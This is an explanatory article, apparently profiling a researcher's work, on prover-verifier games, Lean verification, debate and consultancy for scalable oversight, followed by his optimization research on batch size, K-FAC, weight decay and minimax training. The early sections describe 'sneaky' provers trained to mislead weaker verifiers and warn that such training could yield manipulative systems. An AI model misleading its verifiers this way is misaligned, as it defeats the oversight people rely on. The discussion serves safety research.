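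The other limitation is that someone has to design a verifier for every task, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, avoids much of this work because a single checker covers a vast range of mathematics. The checker goes through every step of a proof and rejects it if any step is invalid.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities record in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading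 it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

A computer can check this proof, but a person can't readily follow it. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, which the same reader could finish in about 21 hours. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks confirmed both versions. The shorter proof is no more certain than the longer one, but a person has a better chance of learning something from it.

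Researchers don't always distinguish the two properties. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether a weak verifier can reject bad answers, while others define it by whether a person can follow the reasoning. The two can differ in ordinary prose as well as in Lean, because an argument can read smoothly but leave out a crucial step that only a stronger model could fill in.

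Where a formal checker such as Lean exists, a learned verifier adds nothing to our confidence in the answer. The checker already rejects every invalid proof, whereas a neural network might accept one that an adversary designed to fool it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do this without reading the proof. A prover-verifier game could help produce a readable explanation, which people may want in order to understand the result, but they wouldn't need it to know whether the result is true.

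### Where there is no formal checker

Much of what people ask AI systems to do can't be put into Lean. In a paper at the 2025 ICLR conference, Hammond and Adam-Day applied the games to code. The verifier had to judge Python programs against descriptions in ordinary English, and they explicitly assumed that turning these descriptions into formal specifications was impractical.

They also generalized the game to allow several provers, several verifiers and any number of messages, so the 2021 game and debate are both special cases. In one new version, the verifier questions two provers that can't communicate. Another is designed so that the verifier learns only whether the claim is true, which might help a company prevent customers from using its model's answers to copy the model.

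The experiment used 4,877 programming problems with correct human solutions. GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into a second solution to each, with a median of seven edits. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and they exchanged messages of up to 150 words. After eight rounds of training, the verifiers in every version of the game outperformed one that had trained alone. Accuracy improved most, by about 11%, in the versions where the verifier could question one or two provers.

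The 11% gain overstates how much the verifier benefited from talking to a prover, because the comparison was weak. The training method kept only the examples that the verifier had judged correctly. The lone verifier accepted few programs to begin with, and this made it accept even fewer. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the method to sometimes replace the verifier's guess with the true answer, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the games hardly changed. But in every version of the game, the new method reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. This matters more for safety than average accuracy does, because a determined adversary would look for those programs.

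Hammond and Adam-Day describe two 2024 experiments that give further reason for caution about relying on a single prover. Both compared debate with "consultancy," in which one model argues for an answer to a judge. Kenton and colleagues, who hadn't trained their models for the task, found that debate beat consultancy but was little better than letting the judge work alone. Arnesen and colleagues did train their models, and the judges became more accurate in debate but not in consultancy. The consultancy results show that a persuasive argument may do little to help a judge who hasn't learned to resist a dishonest prover over many rounds, as the verifier does in a prover-verifier game.

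The same problem arises when someone skips the training and asks one language model to check another. *Trust but Verify* (2026) sets out the theory behind such checks. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of surviving each round, it has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving ten. But the paper warns that a language model near the limit of its ability may miss flaws or reject good arguments. Repetition helps only if each round offers a fresh chance to catch the error, and a model that doesn't understand a step is likely to miss the mistake in it every time.

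Prover-verifier games have therefore served scalable oversight mostly as a training method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly used them to make a model's outputs easier to check, whereas Amit and colleagues' verifier checks each answer when someone uses the model. After training like OpenAI's, a person or another system still has to check the answers. That training also relied on a reliable source of correct answers, as did the code experiment, where test cases exposed the bugs. The training would help with work that nobody can grade only if models that learned to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers also did so on that work, and none of these studies tested whether they do.

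The training is risky because it rewards a strong model for misleading a weaker one. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this could produce systems that are good at manipulating people, and that their current methods don't guarantee safety. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover's flawed solutions could help train other models to find mistakes.

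## Zhang's research on training networks and solving games

Most of Zhang's academic papers are about gradient descent, which training a prover and a verifier depends on. They cover what limits its speed, how to make it faster, and why it can fail when two players learn against each other. Grosse co-wrote most of them.

Nearly all of this work involves curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes along a direction in parameter space. In a direction of high curvature, the loss is like a narrow valley, and a large step overshoots the bottom. The same step makes little progress in a direction of low curvature, but plain gradient descent has to use one step size for both.

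### Batch size and the noisy quadratic model

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope at each step from a random batch of examples, because calculating it exactly would take the whole training set. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate, and many chips can share the work. At first, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed, but past a critical batch size the returns diminish quickly. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019), Zhang, Li and colleagues studied how the critical batch size depends on the training method.

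They used the noisy quadratic model, a simplification in which the loss is a bowl with a different curvature in each direction. If θ is the distance from the bottom along a direction of curvature h, one step gives:

θ_new = (1 − αh)θ + α√(c/B) ε

Here α is the step size, B is the batch size, c is the noise variance for a single example, and ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term shrinks the error, and the second adds variance of α²c/B at every step. Eventually the two effects balance, and the expected loss in that direction settles at αc / (2B(2 − αh)).

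Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 and another 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, the error halves in about 7 steps in the steep direction and about 690 in the flat one. A larger step size would reduce the error faster in the flat direction but raise the noise floor, and the steep direction would diverge at step sizes above 2.

With small batches, noise limits the step size. Doubling the batch size then allows steps about twice as large without raising the loss at which training levels off, so training takes about half as many steps. Once batches are large enough that the steep directions of the loss limit the step size instead, increasing the batch size further doesn't help.

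Momentum, a common addition to SGD, adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. In the long run, this turns a step size of α into an effective step size of α/(1 − β), which is ten times larger when β is 0.9. At small batches momentum doesn't help, because plain SGD could use that larger step size and train at the same speed with the same noise. At large batches momentum allows effective step sizes that would make plain SGD diverge. Plain SGD's limit is 2/h, where h is the curvature in the steepest direction, but with β at 0.9 the effective step size can go up to 38/h.

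Preconditioning rescales the gradient so that flat directions get longer steps. Dividing each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction makes the error shrink at the same rate in every direction. But this also amplifies the noise in flat directions, so preconditioning helps most when a large batch keeps the noise small.

Zhang and his co-authors then tested these predictions on four types of image network and one small language model. They tuned every method separately at each batch size and counted the steps needed to reach a target. As predicted, momentum gave no benefit at small batch sizes and extended the range in which larger batches helped. K-FAC, a preconditioned method explained below, had the largest critical batch size in every test. The simulations had also suggested that preconditioning makes momentum less useful, but this held in only some of the tests.

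The model therefore matched the experiments in overall pattern, and Zhang and colleagues did not report a measure of how closely the curves fit. They also counted steps rather than time, and a K-FAC step takes more computation than a plain one. Still, the model runs in seconds, while the equivalent experiments can take weeks.

Recent work on language models supports the main idea. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) trained models on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP was best for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million Shampoo was best and SOAP came third. Both methods precondition each layer's gradient with matrices estimated during training, as K-FAC does. So curvature-based methods can do well on language models, though these models were small by current standards, with about 85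 million parameters in their hidden layers.

The evidence on momentum is less direct. Dang and her co-authors tried hundreds of rules for adjusting an optimizer's settings as the batch grows, and the best ones left momentum unchanged. They consider this consistent with the 2019 prediction, but they didn't compare training with and without momentum.

One of their theorems qualifies the 2019 results. They proved that on some noisy quadratics, well-tuned SGD beats Newton's method (which divides by the full curvature) at a batch size of 1 but loses to it at large batches. In the 2019 simulations, preconditioning helped a little even at very small batches. The results differ because Zhang's team assumed that the noise in each direction was proportional to its curvature, which leaves little noise in flat directions for preconditioning to amplify. In the 2026 counterexample, all the noise is in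 the flat direction. The 2019 assumption held closely for a convolutional image network but only moderately well for a transformer, so the 2019 prediction for small batches is less reliable for language models.

Dang and colleagues also showed that a few steep directions can matter a lot. Partway through training a language model, they switched to a batch 16 times larger but kept the small-batch updates in the steepest 768 of the model's 85 million directions. For most of the run, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss that the switch caused. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3%.

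Training with large batches can also make a network perform worse on new data, perhaps because some noise is useful. Zhang co-wrote a study that added noise back to large-batch gradients, with a covariance structure chosen to resemble that of small-batch noise. This improved results on new data without lengthening training.

### Natural gradient and K-FAC

Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much the network's predictions change, whereas ordinary gradient descent measures it by how far the parameters move. The natural gradient update is θ ← θ − ηF⁻¹∇L, where η is the step size and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the parameters.

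For example, suppose a network has one parameter w, an output u = 10w and a loss of ½(u − y)², where y is the correct output. The gradient is 10(u − y), so an ordinary step changes the output by −100η(u − y). A natural gradient step divides the gradient by F, which is 10², or 100, so it changes the output by −η(u − y). If the output were 1,000w, the natural gradient step would still change it by −η(u − y), but the change from an ordinary step would be 10,000 times as large for the same error.

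For a real network, F is far too big to use. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of F has a trillion entries. K-FAC, which James Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, replaces that part with two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The approximation treats the inputs and those gradients as independent, which isn't strictly true but makes the inverse quick to calculate.

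Before 2019, researchers had proved that gradient descent can reach zero training error on very wide neural networks, but nobody had proved this for natural gradient descent on nonlinear networks. In *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019) showed that with step size η, the squared error after k steps is at most (1 − η)^k times its starting value. At a step size of 0.5, the error at least halves every step. In the limit of infinite width, one step is enough to reach zero training error. Comparable proofs for gradient descent allowed only step sizes that shrink as the number of training examples grows.

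The proof requires two conditions. At the start of training, small parameter changes must be able to move the output on each training example independently. The effect of those changes must also stay almost constant during training, which means the network behaves nearly like a linear one. Zhang and colleagues proved that both conditions hold with high probability for a sufficiently wide two-layer network with squared-error loss when only the first layer learns. The required width grows with the fourth power of the number of examples. They also proved that K-FAC converges, at a rate that depends on how evenly the input data vary in different directions.

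These assumptions are far from ordinary practice. The theorem uses exact gradients from the full training set, and the networks' parameters barely change from their starting values. It explains why natural gradient can be fast but doesn't predict how much time K-FAC would save on a language model.

Zhang used the same mathematics to make networks smaller. EigenDamage, his pruning paper with Wang, Grosse and Fidler, rotates each layer's weights into coordinates derived from K-FAC before removing any. The weights depend less on one another in those coordinates, so it is easier to judge which ones can be removed. His other pruning paper, GraSP, removes connections before training begins and tries to keep those needed for gradient descent.

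Very deep networks usually need skip connections, which let a signal bypass some of the layers. In *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Zhang, Martens and Aleksandar Botev trained deep networks without skip connections by changing the nonlinear function applied in each layer. Their networks reached an accuracy competitive with that of networks with skip connections.

### What weight decay does

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. It helps even in networks with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's signals so that doubling all the layer's weights doesn't change its output. The textbook explanation, that small weights help a network do better on new data by keeping it simple, can't be right for these networks.

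In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the reasons. The table gives the test accuracy of one of their networks, ResNet32, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

| Method | Batch normalization | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | No | 85.47% | 86.63% |
| SGD | Yes | 86.13% | 90.65% |
| K-FAC | No | 85.24% | 90.64% |
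| K-FAC | Yes | 89.94% | 90.91% |

SGD gained most with batch normalization and K-FAC gained most without it, which is hard to explain with a single cause.

With SGD and batch normalization, weight decay improved accuracy by keeping the effective step size larger. Batch normalization makes only the direction of a layer's weights matter, and a step changes that direction less when the weights are large. Without weight decay the weights grew, and the effective step size fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 passes through the data. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a network without weight decay but rescaled its weights after every pass to match the size of those in a network trained with it. This closed almost the entire gap in accuracy. The test is the strongest evidence in the paper because it reproduced the benefit by changing only the suspected cause.

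Zhang and his coauthors found that when a network is trained with K-FAC and without batch normalization, weight decay makes its output less sensitive to small changes in the input. They proved this for an idealized linear network. In ResNet32, weight decay cut a measure of this sensitivity from 2,115 to 64 with K-FAC, but only from 2,765 to 1,074 with SGD. The link between lower sensitivity and better accuracy is only a correlation.

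The third mechanism involves damping, a constant that K-FAC adds to its curvature estimate for stability. With batch normalization, the estimated curvature shrinks as the weights grow, until the constant is much larger than the estimate and K-FAC turns into ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small. Zhang and colleagues ran these accuracy tests only on image classifiers, and they said they wouldn't be surprised if there were other mechanisms.

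### Turning weight noise into uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight and no measure of how strongly the data support it. A prediction is uncertain if it varies across plausible weights. Fitting the distribution is difficult because it covers millions of weights that depend on one another.

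Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference*, found that natural gradient descent already does most of the work. At each step, their method draws random weights around the current average, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the average. The covariance of the random draws is essentially:

Σ = (NF + I/s²)⁻¹

N is the number of training examples, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the weights before seeing any data. If N is 10,000 and s² is 1, the standard deviation is 0.01 in a direction where F is 1 and about 0.71 in a direction where F is 0.0001, because the data constrain the weights less in the second direction. The matrix that scales the steps therefore also measures the uncertainty in the weights.

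Noisy K-FAC uses K-FAC's approximation of F, so it can represent dependencies between weights in the same layer. A simpler version based on Adam treats all the weights as independent. On CIFAR-10, without batch normalization or extra training images made by flipping and cropping, noisy K-FAC reached 85.52% accuracy and ordinary K-FAC reached 82.39%. Noisy K-FAC has built-in weight decay, and ordinary K-FAC reached 83.51% when given the same amount, so about two of the three points of improvement came from the noise. With both batch normalization and the extra images, the advantage disappeared.

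To check the uncertainty estimates, Zhang and colleagues compared them with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more exact method, on eight small datasets. Noisy K-FAC's estimates had correlations of 0.60 to 0.96 with the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimates, higher than noisy Adam's on every dataset. When the methods used their estimates to choose which examples to have labeled next, they sometimes did worse than with random examples. This happened even to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on data about the strength of concrete, so the problem was partly the rule for choosing examples. In three simulated control tasks, noisy K-FAC helped a reinforcement learning agent explore.

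Bae, Zhang and Grosse (2018) improved the variance estimates for individual weights in *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient*, and their method outperformed noisy K-FAC. Zhang, Shengyang Sun, Grosse and others also developed functional Bayesian networks, which let researchers specify prior beliefs about the function a network computes, because beliefs about a single weight are hard to interpret. Their Neural Kernel Network learns to combine simple measures of similarity between data points for use in Gaussian processes, which also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. Zhang also co-wrote a benchmark that compared model-based reinforcement learning methods, which learn to predict their environment, on the same simulated tasks.

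### When two players learn at once

A minimax problem has one player who minimizes a quantity and another who maximizes it. Following the slope can fail even in the simplest case, f(x, y) = xy, where x minimizes and y maximizes. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players update at once with a step size of 0.1, the rule is:

x_new = x − 0.1y, y_new = y + 0.1x

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01. After 100 steps the distance has grown by about 64%, and the players keep spiraling outward.

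If the second player instead waits and responds to the first player's new position, then y_new = y + 0.1x_new. The quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy then stays constant, so their distance from the equilibrium can never rise more than about 5% above its starting value. The players still circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

Other researchers had already established this contrast. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, extended it to games in which each player's payoff also curves with that player's own choices, which pulls both players toward the equilibrium. Let L be the largest curvature or interaction in the game, μ the smallest curvature, and κ the ratio L/μ. With simultaneous updates of step size α, the inward pull is proportional to αμ and the outward drift can be as large as about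 α²L². The step size must therefore be around μ/L² or smaller, so the number of steps grows with κ². Alternating updates remove the drift, so α can be around 1/L and the number of steps grows only with κ.

When κ is 100, the proved rates near the equilibrium give a tenfold reduction in distance after about 92,000 simultaneous steps or 460 alternating ones. The alternating rate matches the rate of more elaborate methods invented to suppress the rotation, which may be why people training networks against each other had seldom needed those methods.

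This proof applies only near an equilibrium. To study play from any starting point, the researchers used integral quadratic constraints, a technique from control theory that treats the algorithm as a feedback system and describes the unknown gradients only by inequalities they must satisfy. A computer then searches for a quantity that is guaranteed to shrink at every step. Zhang had helped bring the technique to games in *A Unified Analysis of First-Order Methods for Smooth Games* (2020), which gave the first global guarantee for negative momentum, a method that subtracts part of the previous step. For alternating updates, the computed bounds again grew in proportion to κ, but only for games where the players interact through a simple product term.

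Zhang and colleagues also tested generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Alternating updates trained these networks faster, and sometimes to better final quality, even though they don't meet the theory's assumptions. The 2021 prover-verifier experiments relied on this result, although that game isn't strictly a minimax problem.

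*On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (Wang, Zhang and Ba, 2019) proposed an algorithm named Follow-the-Ridge for games in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. Alternating the players' updates doesn't determine which of them commits first. In one of the paper's examples, the leader chooses x to minimize f(x, y) = −3x² + 4xy − y², and the follower chooses y to maximize it. The follower's best response is y = 2x. Substituting this gives f = x², so the leader should choose x = 0. But simultaneous gradient updates move away from that solution from almost any starting point, however small the steps.

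The line y = 2x is the ridge. Suppose the players are on it at (1, 2) and the step size is 0.1. The leader moves to 0.8. Without a correction, the follower stays at 2 because the slope at its old position is zero, although its best response is now 1.6. Follow-the-Ridge adds a correction that moves the follower by twice the leader's change, so the players land on (0.8, 1.6) and continue along the ridge to the solution.

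In general, the correction comes from the second derivatives of f. Wang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, the algorithm settles only at local minimax points, where neither player can improve by a small change once the follower's response is taken into account. Ordinary updates can settle at false solutions, such as a point where the follower's choice is its worst instead of its best. The correction also removes the rotation near a solution, so ordinary momentum speeds up the algorithm.

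They extended the method to Stackelberg games in which the players have separate losses, the class that includes verifier-first training. But each step requires solving equations with the follower's second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation when the follower is a large network. The convergence guarantee is also only local. The algorithm is still being proposed for use in other fields. *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) includes it among the ways to train a quantum model, relying on the original proof of convergence.
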